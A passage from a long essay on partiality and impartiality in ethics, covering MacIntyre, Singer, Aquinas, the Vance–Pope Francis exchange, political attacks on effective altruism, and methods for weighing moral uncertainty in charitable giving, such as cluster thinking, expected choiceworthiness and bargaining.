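In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar case about countries. He first separates patriotism from attitudes that resemble it. Someone who supports the United States because it stands for freedom is loyal to freedom, and a foreigner could support it for the same reason. Gratitude doesn't explain patriotism either, since people can be grateful to many institutions without being loyal to them. Patriots value their country's achievements partly because the country is theirs.

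On the liberal view that MacIntyre describes, it doesn't matter where someone learned morality, just as it doesn't matter who taught them mathematics. On the alternative he sets out, people only ever learn the morality of a particular society. Many societies tell children to honour their parents, but they differ about what this requires and even about what a father is. The good things that justify moral rules are also particular, because people enjoy them in one community, with certain other people. People are weak, so they need those around them to expect them to behave well. MacIntyre concludes that someone who lost the life of their community would lose their reason to be moral.

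He thinks this loyalty must sometimes conflict with impartial morality. If two communities need the same land to survive, an impartial judge will count each person equally, while a patriot will try to get the land for their own community and may go to war for it.

Liberals reply that people first learn moral rules in a local form and later realise that the rules apply to everyone. MacIntyre's account also doesn't show that people owe more to those who taught them. Someone can learn kindness in a village and practise it towards foreigners, and many communities teach their children to do that. MacIntyre said he couldn't give good reasons for choosing one side, and he accepted that patriotism is a permanent source of moral danger.

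In *Patriotism and Character*, Birondo models patriotism on Aristotle's account of friendship. The resulting view falls between MacIntyre's and a more moderate one. A good friend will do a great deal for a friend but won't help them rob someone, and a patriot could set similar limits.

### An impartial case for partiality

In *Outsiders*, Singer accepts some special duties, but only those that there is an impartial reason for people to recognise. He doesn't trust intuition about them because it has changed so much. When the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick listed the people to whom his contemporaries thought they owed special kindness, he included parents, friends, neighbours and fellow countrymen, and added that "perhaps" one should also favour one's own race.

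Parents' love for their children is easily justified by its effects. Some early Israeli kibbutzim raised children communally and discouraged parents from showing special affection for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold them. Trying to suppress such love would cause misery, and children do better with loving parents. Friendship is justified because few people can live happily without it, and gratitude because it encourages people to help each other. A distant cousin has a special claim only where relatives have a system of mutual help, as they do in parts of rural India.

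Favoring compatriots does badly on this test. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that it is efficient for each state to look after its own citizens, just as a hospital makes one doctor responsible for each patient. Singer replied that this works only if every state has enough resources. When he was writing, 1,000 dollars was three times the average annual income in some countries, but would barely support an American family for a month.

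Singer agrees that a husband shouldn't be thinking about impartial reasons during the rescue. But he reverses Williams's phrase, saying that people who never examine their loyalties have "one thought too few". Without such reflection, they couldn't tell family love from racial loyalty, which once seemed just as natural.

This is a good answer to the charge that impartial people must make cold husbands and friends. It explains less convincingly why parents have special duties. Suppose researchers found that communally raised children did just as well and that parents soon stopped minding the arrangement. Under Singer's test, parents would then owe their own children nothing extra, but many would still think they did owe them more. People can also reject racism without his test, by saying that sharing a skin colour isn't a relationship and that no loyalty entitles anyone to enslave or attack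 other people.

Evolution helps to explain why some loyalties are so strong. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when:

r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, is a half for a child or full sibling and an eighth for a first cousin. The rule helps explain why parents in nearly every culture love their children, but it is a poor guide to obligation. Adoptive parents owe their children as much as other parents do, even though their r is usually close to zero.

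The rule explains even less about patriotism, because two citizens of a large country are barely more related than two strangers. Singer doubts that people feel much natural affection for others just for being compatriots, except during wars and other national crises. He also says that a feeling's biological or cultural origin is not a sound reason to base morality on it. That seems right, but as Berker argued about the trolley cases, a feeling's origin doesn't show that it is mistaken either. Singer approves of parental love, which evolution clearly shaped.

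### Vance, Pope Francis and the order of loves

In late January 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that "your compassion belongs first to your fellow citizens". He described a Christian idea that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their fellow citizens, and only then attend to the rest of the world. Pepinster reports in *The Christian theology underpinning America First* that Vance was answering questions about violent crime by immigrants, at a time when the administration was cutting foreign aid.

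Rory Stewart, a former British minister, called this "less Christian and more pagan tribal". Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, the right order of loves, and asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to his own children as to a stranger thousands of miles away.

On 10 February, Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" (Francis 2025, *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*). He thought people should learn the true order of loves from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller rescues an injured stranger. Francis didn't name Vance, but *Pope to U.S.: Migration policies built on force, not truth*, on the American bishops' website (USCCB), treats the passage as a reply to him. The letter was mainly a political protest against mass deportations, though Francis accepted that nations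 may regulate migration and protect themselves from violent criminals.

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas supports part of each man's view. In the *Summa Theologica* (online as CCEL's *Whether we ought to do good to those rather who are more…*), he says people should do the most good to those closest to them, as a fire gives most heat to what is nearest. But he adds that someone should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before their own father, if the father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another needs more help, he thinks no general rule settles whom to help, so a prudent person has to judge.

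Aquinas also quotes Augustine, who wrote that since nobody can help everyone, people should mainly help those whom time, place or chance has brought close to them. Augustine treats closeness as a way to divide up the work of helping, much as Goodin does. In 1972, Singer supported his own position by quoting Aquinas's view that whatever people have beyond their needs belongs by right to the poor.

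Vance was therefore correct that Christian tradition ranks obligations, but the ranking applies when other things are equal. The answer to his question to Stewart is obvious, but like Caplan's appeal to common sense, it refutes only an extreme view and doesn't show how much a rich country should do for poor ones.

The American Conservative defended Vance by comparing the government to a parent who gives generously to charity while their own children live in squalor. The comparison has some force, because officials spend other people's money and have duties to those people. But before the cuts, foreign aid was only about 1 per cent of federal spending, so the government was more like a parent who gives away one dollar in a hundred. The comparison also has little bearing on private donors, who spend their own money.

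### Effective altruism as a political enemy

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded permission to use the AI company Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said military contractors could no longer do business with it.

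Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not company executives, should control the armed forces. People can reasonably hold that view, but it has nothing to do with what Americans owe to foreigners. Someone who cared only about Americans could also object to mass surveillance of Americans. The department was disputing what it could do with a product, and calling the company's terms an ideology helped its side. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, but neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

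William Thibeau made a more philosophical attack in the magazine Compact in July 2026, calling effective altruism "constitutively blind to what makes a civilization worth preserving". He starts from a parent's love for a daughter, which he says effective altruists see as an evolutionary defect. He then borrows MacIntyre's account of the modern bureaucrat, who claims authority from a supposedly neutral science of human affairs. Thibeau argues that effective altruists claim authority in the same way when they turn all good things into numbers such as lives saved.

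Part of this objection is serious, and it overlaps with Crary's critique from the left. A language or a form of worship may matter to people in ways that counting lives can't measure, and someone who cared only about the count might let it disappear. But Thibeau exaggerates what effective altruists believe about families. Singer has called it an emotional flaw that people give to a sick child on television and ignore children they can't see, but he defends parents' special love for their own children. MacIntyre is also an awkward ally for Thibeau, because he rejects all modern systematic politics, including conservatism, in a passage from *After Virtue* reprinted in Mars Hill Audio's *The problem with patriotism in secular democracies*.

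Thibeau, who runs a military project at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, ends with demands about government contracts. He wants AI companies to disclose the values they train into their models, and to certify that systems they sell to the government will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto". These demands may be sensible, but they don't follow from the value of loving one's own family, country and faith. Someone could support them all and still think a foreign child matters as much as an American one.

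In September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, the department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration portrayed effective altruists as the enemy. According to Scribner, officials argued that safety rules would let China overtake the United States, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

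The dispute was mostly about facts, not the conflict of loyalties that the slogan suggests. If there were a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone, the expected number of American deaths would be about 3.4 million, and a patriot who had never thought about foreigners would want to prevent that. A patriot who thought the danger was imaginary and the threat from China was real would want to develop AI faster, and so would an impartial person who believed the same things.

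In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race* (2025), Erwin claimed that effective altruism's own principles put helping all mankind above helping families and neighbours. But those principles call for impartiality only in people's giving, not in their family lives.

In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, published that October, Singer (2026) rejects the accusation that effective altruists are "putting shrimp over families", a phrase he attributes to an internal White House memo. He points out that donors have given 1.4 billion dollars through GiveWell to charities that GiveWell expects will save over 340,000 lives with the money, or about one life for every 4,100 dollars. He also says that the movement is more popular than Trump among people who know what it stands for, and that the administration's aid cuts have probably caused hundreds of thousands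 of deaths.

If these figures are right, effective altruists have done a great deal of good and the cuts did enormous harm. But neither the figures nor Trump's unpopularity addresses the view that Americans should help Americans first. Singer answered that view much better in 2004, when he asked what could justify the preference.

### How much a stranger may claim

Effective altruists often reply that their project covers only the money and time people set aside for helping others, so it doesn't require anyone to neglect their family. Singer made a similar point in a 2015 exchange in Boston Review, suggesting that someone whose child had died of leukaemia might give a little to leukaemia research and more to a charity that does more good. He also quoted Julia Wise, who with her husband gives away half their income. She said the rest left plenty of room for what mattered most to them, including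 raising their daughter.

This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists must abandon their families, but it leaves open how much to set aside. Suppose someone earns 60,000 dollars a year and gives a tenth to buy mosquito nets. At 5,500 dollars per life, the gift prevents about 1.1 deaths, and another 6,000 dollars would prevent about as many. The definition of effective altruism doesn't settle whether to give the second 6,000, but the stronger version of Singer's principle requires people to keep giving until they would lose something as important as what they prevent.

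The reply also doesn't help the donor who wants to repay the hospice that cared for their father. They could avoid effective altruists' objection by calling the $5,000 family money instead of charity, but it would be strange if what they should do depended on the label. It would be more honest to say that they owe something to both the hospice and strangers, and to ask which claim is stronger.

The same question arises within families. Suppose a couple could spend 55,000 dollars either on an operation to save their child or on enough bed nets to save ten other children. If they added up the benefits, they would choose the operation only if they gave their own child more than ten times the usual weight. Now suppose a 1,100-dollar summer camp would do the child as much good as doubling a very poor person's income for a year. Spent on nets, that money would save a fifth of a life, which on GiveWell's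 moral weights is worth about 23 times as much as the camp. Parents who gave their child 15 times the usual weight would therefore pay for the operation but not the camp.

Most parents who could afford both the operation and the camp would pay for them, and many would think it absurd to consult a number. Someone who believes in special obligations can explain this without using numbers. On this view, the parents owe their child the operation, and they may also pay for the camp, though they don't owe it, because people are entitled to spend part of their lives and money on those they love.

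Singer would allow less. In *Outsiders*, he says that parents should meet their children's needs and more important wants and make them feel loved, but needn't satisfy every desire. He thinks they should also teach their children that others need help far more. He therefore disagrees with most parents mainly about how much they may spend on things their children could easily do without.

The disagreement about compatriots is larger, because Singer sees little reason to favour them at all. But even someone who thinks Americans should come first has to decide whether a small benefit to an American should outweigh the life of a child abroad. Aquinas thought that extreme need could sometimes put a stranger ahead of one's own father, and it would be odd to give a fellow citizen a stronger claim than a father. Vance and Thibeau defend the order of people's loves without saying how much a stranger's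 greater need should count against it.

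## Ways to combine calculation, intuition, rules and tradition

A donor who feels a duty to both the hospice and strangers abroad needs some way to weigh the two. Philosophers and grantmakers have developed several methods. Some help donors decide how far to trust an estimate that conflicts with experience or common sense, and others what to do when they aren't sure which moral theory is true.

### One model or several perspectives

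In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky distinguished two ways of making decisions. A person who uses sequence thinking builds one model of the problem, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion that follows. A person who uses cluster thinking considers the problem from several perspectives, sees which option looks best from each, and limits the influence of very uncertain perspectives.

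Karnofsky imagined choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research might help humanity settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces each estimate to account for doubts. In his example, Karnofsky halves the vaccine estimate twice and cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and then 95 per cent, which leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one eight-thousandth of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by imagining trillions of people on other planets.

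A cluster thinker uses the same information but treats the enormous estimate as one weak point in the space charity's favour. They choose the vaccine charity because it has a good estimate that is probably not far wrong, is better organised, has more support from experts, and belongs to a type of charity with a better record. This approach goes further than adjusting each estimate towards a prior, because it limits the weight an uncertain argument can have. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

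The cap protects people from a single bad step in an argument. Karnofsky mentions the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them. The case has ten steps, and Hanson gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the steps are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 11 per cent. If one step really has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the figure falls to about 1 in 750,000. Similarly, a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping off a roof should just not jump, rather than try to correct for being drunk and recalculate.

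Karnofsky also pointed out that successful forecasters combine many models. This is weaker support than it seems for limiting any one model's influence, because averaging doesn't do that. If nine models predict that a grant will save 10 lives and a tenth predicts a million, the average is about 100,000. A model so far from the others may well contain a mistake, but the success of averaging doesn't show that people should cap its influence.

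Karnofsky recommended sequence thinking for finding and exploring ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice. A long chain of reasoning can lead to an idea nobody has considered, and other people can check each step, whereas cluster thinkers tend to stay close to what is normal. He himself first resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because the argument looked naive, but he changed his mind when he learned how much research supported it.

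Helen Toner, one of Karnofsky's readers, reasonably objected that cluster thinking looks a lot like rationalisation, since someone who loses one argument can simply produce another. Karnofsky admitted that he often confuses cluster thinking with rationalisation. As a partial remedy, Nick Beckstead, another reader, suggested re-examining all one's other arguments whenever somebody refutes one.

Robert Wiblin worried more about scale. If the space charity has top marks for potential impact but loses overall, it would still lose if astronomers discovered that the universe is 10²² times larger than they had thought, because its marks for impact can't go any higher. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes, but make them when the most is at stake. They can also be too loyal to convention, and Karnofsky accepted that a preference for the normal can support terrible beliefs.

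### Numbers within guard rails

Chappell thinks that obeying estimates and ignoring them are both mistakes, and that many critics of effective altruism assume these are the only options. Training a guide dog costs about 50,000 dollars, while 50 dollars may save the sight of someone with trachoma, an eye infection. The money for one dog could help 1,000 people with trachoma. Even if the treatment cost ten times as much, the money would help 100, so a donor who refuses to look at the numbers misses a chance to help many more people.

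Chappell thinks people should distrust a calculation in favour of theft or murder, because its author has probably left something out. A proof that 1 equals 0 must contain an error, even if the reader hasn't found it yet, and an estimate in favour of stealing deserves a milder form of the same suspicion. Chappell advises people to look for large benefits while acting with integrity, respecting people's rights and legitimate laws, and avoiding manipulation and deceit except where common sense approves of them.

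These guard rails are easy to enforce, because outsiders can find out whether a charity lied without knowing how its staff reasoned. But Chappell relies on good judgement within them, and two sensible people can look at the same estimates and choose different charities. The exception for common sense also needs care, because it presumably covers lying to a murderer about where someone is hiding, and a fundraiser might think it also covers a misleadingly flattering annual report.

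Chappell defends this approach by pointing to its expected results and asks critics to describe one that would do better. The guard rails are therefore tools for getting good results, as in the two-level view, rather than side constraints.

### When the moral theory is uncertain

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should rarely be certain of one moral theory, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident about most things. They cite research in which people who said they were 98 per cent sure of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

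Acting on whichever theory seems likeliest can be reckless. The book describes a doctor who thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases. Each of two drugs cures one disease completely but kills a patient who has the other. A third drug almost completely cures both. It is never the best drug, but the doctor should obviously prescribe it. The book recommends treating moral doubts in the same way, by maximising expected choiceworthiness:

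expected choiceworthiness = sum of (credence in each theory × how strongly that theory favours the act)

Credence is how likely someone thinks a theory is to be true. Suppose a funder could raise an extra 50,000 dollars by exaggerating its results, which would save ten lives at 5,000 dollars each. The funder's director has 80 per cent credence in a theory that counts only lives saved, and 20 per cent in a theory on which this deceit is as bad as letting 100 people die:

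0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

The director should therefore tell the truth, despite being 80 per cent sure that exaggerating would be right. Exaggerating would be the better choice only if the director's credence in the second theory fell below about 9 per cent.

The result depends mostly on the figure of −100, and it is hard to say where that figure comes from. If the second theory scored the deceit at −30, the total would be +2 and the director should exaggerate. Many theories contain no such number, only the claim that deceit is wrong. If an absolute ban counts as minus infinity, even the slightest credence in it determines the result. Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) questions whether such a ban should prevail when someone has only 7 per cent credence in Kant's ethics.

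*Moral Uncertainty* recommends the calculation only for theories that share a scale. For theories that merely rank options, it uses the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher a theory ranks it. This rule needs no shared scale, but adding a new option can change which of the existing options wins. Suppose theories with 60 per cent of one's credence rank A above B, and theories with the other 40 per cent rank B above A, so A wins. Now add an option C, which the first theories rank last and the second rank between B and A. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A by 1.4 to 1.2, although every theory still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

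A moral parliament is another way to avoid a common scale. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to their credence in it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. Each delegate needs to know only what their own theory prefers. But under simple majority voting, the 80 per cent in the director's parliament would approve the exaggeration however much the others objected. Toby Ord and Toby Newberry suggested a rule under which each side's chance of winning matches its share of the votes, which gives even a small group something to bargain with.

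### Dividing the money

Funders can also divide their budget among several worldviews, or sets of moral and factual beliefs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) adopted this approach and called it "worldview diversification". It set aside money for each worldview instead of putting everything into the one it found most plausible.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), defend a version in which the share of money spent according to each theory equals one's credence in it. They imagine Jane, who has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40 per cent in one that favours local soup kitchens. On each theory, the favoured option is five times as good as the other. The expected choiceworthiness of deworming is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4 per dollar, compared with 2.6 for soup kitchens, so maximising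 expected choiceworthiness would mean giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think it is more natural for Jane to divide her money 60 to 40.

They also describe two problems with dividing. Many choices are all or nothing, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. Dividing can also be wasteful. If Jane were torn between a theory on which more births are good and one on which all births are bad, she would give half to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two gifts would cancel out.

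To fix this, they treat the theories as traders who can make deals. Suppose each theory scores spending everything on its own favourite at +10, on its rival's at −10 and on bed nets at +3. Dividing the money gives both sides zero, so both would rather buy nets. When several deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the highest value of:

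first theory's gain from the deal × second theory's gain from the deal

Buying nets gives 3 × 3, or 9. If one theory's scores were all multiplied by ten, every product would be ten times larger and the same deal would win. A theory therefore can't gain control of the budget through astronomically high scores for its cause.

The method used to combine conflicting views can change where most of a donor's money goes. *How the Donor Compass model works* (2026) describes a tool that recommends how to divide donations, built by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism. In one example, a donor with 10 million dollars has 20 per cent credence in a view that takes estimates about the far future at face value, and 80 per cent in a view that gives little weight to the most favourable 2.5 per cent of simulated results. Dividing the money in proportion to credence sends 8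 million dollars to GiveWell and 2 million to a biosecurity fund, while maximising expected choiceworthiness sends all 10 million to the biosecurity fund.

The biosecurity fund scores about 10³¹ on the first view, because preventing extinction could allow so many people to live. On the sceptical view, the fund's expected effect is harmful, so its score is negative, but only about a twentieth as large. GiveWell scores about 20,000 on both views. On these figures, GiveWell would score higher overall only if the donor's credence in the first view were below about 4 per cent.

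In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), who leads Rethink Priorities, ran a broader test with the organisation's moral parliament tool. Davis kept the moral and factual beliefs fixed and changed only the method of combining them. The method determined whether at least 75 per cent of the money went to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing global catastrophes. Under one method, the Borda count, adding a single project on the worst methods of pest control changed the results substantially.

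Davis concludes that nobody should be confident that any one cause is best, and leans towards spreading money among several. Davis doesn't think intuition solves the problem. We know from common sense that extinction would be bad and that poverty is bad, but not how much to spend on each.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which gives money according to a model of this kind. The argument for writing down the trade-offs, as with GiveWell's moral weights, was that critics could then see them. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than 700,000 dollars. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model now averages the results of six methods, down from nine at launch, and weights each by the staff's credence in it. Averaging prevents any one method from determining the result alone, but the staff still have to choose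 the methods and the weights.

The model also has to give every option a score, which suits consequentialism much better than deontology. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model's deontological views only imitate the theories' recommendations, without following their reasoning. Nick Laing, commenting on the launch, worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, which could affect many judgement calls. Davis disputed this description of the team and replied that critics could check the published inputs and point out any they thought were wrong.

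### One decision by each method

Suppose the funder that could exaggerate its results has 10 million dollars to give and three options. Bed nets would save 2,000 lives. A mutual aid society, which has supported widows and orphans in one district for 150 years, would do about as much good as saving 300 lives, though the estimate may leave a lot out. A campaign to change a national health policy has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5 million lives, or 5,000 lives in expectation.

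| Method | Where the money goes | Exaggerate the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence thinking | All to the campaign | Yes, if discovery seems unlikely enough |
| Cluster thinking | Nets | No |
| Chappell's middle position | Nets or the campaign | No |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | All to nets | No |
| Dividing by credence | 5 million to nets, 3 million to the campaign, 2 million to the society | No answer without a further rule |

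Sequence thinking favours the campaign as long as its chance of success is above 1 in 2,500. The decision to exaggerate also depends on a guess. If a scandal would cost the funder 10 million dollars in later gifts, which would have saved 2,000 lives, lying can be expected to save more lives than it loses when the chance of discovery is below 1 in 200. The funder wants the money and has never tested such a guess, so by Heiner's condition a rule against lying would be safer.

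A cluster thinker might rate each option from 1 to 5 on its estimated effect, its evidence and the organisation's record. If nets score 4, 5 and 4, the society 2, 3 and 5, and the campaign 5, 1 and 2, nets win with 13 points, against 10 for the society and 8 for the campaign. Because scores stop at 5, the campaign would still total 8 even if it could save 500 million lives. But the result also depends on which criteria the funder chooses. If the funder adds local people's trust, and nets score 2, the society 5 and the campaign 1, nets and the society tie at 15. Someone who wanted to fund the society could easily find a fifth criterion that put it ahead.

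Chappell's approach rules out the exaggeration before anyone estimates the risk of discovery. The choice between nets and the campaign depends on whether 1 in 1,000 is a sensible estimate or made up. The society would need evidence that it does far more than the estimate suggests. Its age alone isn't enough, but would count for something if the society met the conditions for trusting a tradition, for example if the widows could reject its help and get support elsewhere.

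For the last two methods, suppose the funder divides its credence among three views. On the cautious view, it should count lives but ignore untested guesses. On the bold view, it should accept long shots. On the loyal view, people owe a great deal to old institutions in their community, and deceit is a serious wrong.

| View | Credence | Nets | Society | Campaign | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
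| Cautious | 50% | 2,000 | 300 | 0 | +10 |
| Bold | 30% | 2,000 | 300 | 5,000 | +10 |
| Loyal | 20% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | −100 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 1,800 | 840 | 1,500 | −12 |

Nets score highest, but this result depends on the scale of the loyal view's scores and on the campaign's chance of success. If the loyal view's scores were all ten times larger, the society would beat nets by 6,240 to 3,600. If the campaign's chance of success were 1 in 500, the campaign would beat nets by 3,000 to 1,800.

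Dividing the money by credence is much steadier, because larger scores don't give a view a larger share. But the funder can't divide the choice of whether to lie, since a smaller exaggeration is still a lie. If the likeliest answer wins, the funder lies, because the cautious and bold views both favour lying and have 80 per cent of the credence between them.

A deal would prevent this. The funder would promise to be honest and would move 100,000 dollars from the society to nets. Suppose that without a deal each view's chance of deciding equals its credence, so there is an 80 per cent chance that the funder exaggerates. By the cautious and bold views' scores, the promise then loses 8 lives in expectation and the transfer gains 17. By the loyal view's scores, the promise gains 80 points and the transfer loses 20, so the deal is better than no deal on every view.

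However, the deal is possible only because the funder considers the grants and the report together. If it considered the report alone, the loyal view would have nothing to offer in exchange. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this problem for bargaining methods, and Kaczmarek and colleagues treat it as the main challenge to their own bargaining method.

In this example, a funder can therefore get almost any answer by choosing the method, the criteria or the scale after seeing which option each one favours. The funder can make this harder by publishing its criteria, weights and list of options before scoring anything. Outsiders can later check whether the money went where the funder said it would, how many people received nets and whether the reports were honest, but they can't check a 20 per cent credence in a moral theory. Even if the campaign failed, they would learn almost nothing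 about whether its chance of success had been 1 in 1,000.
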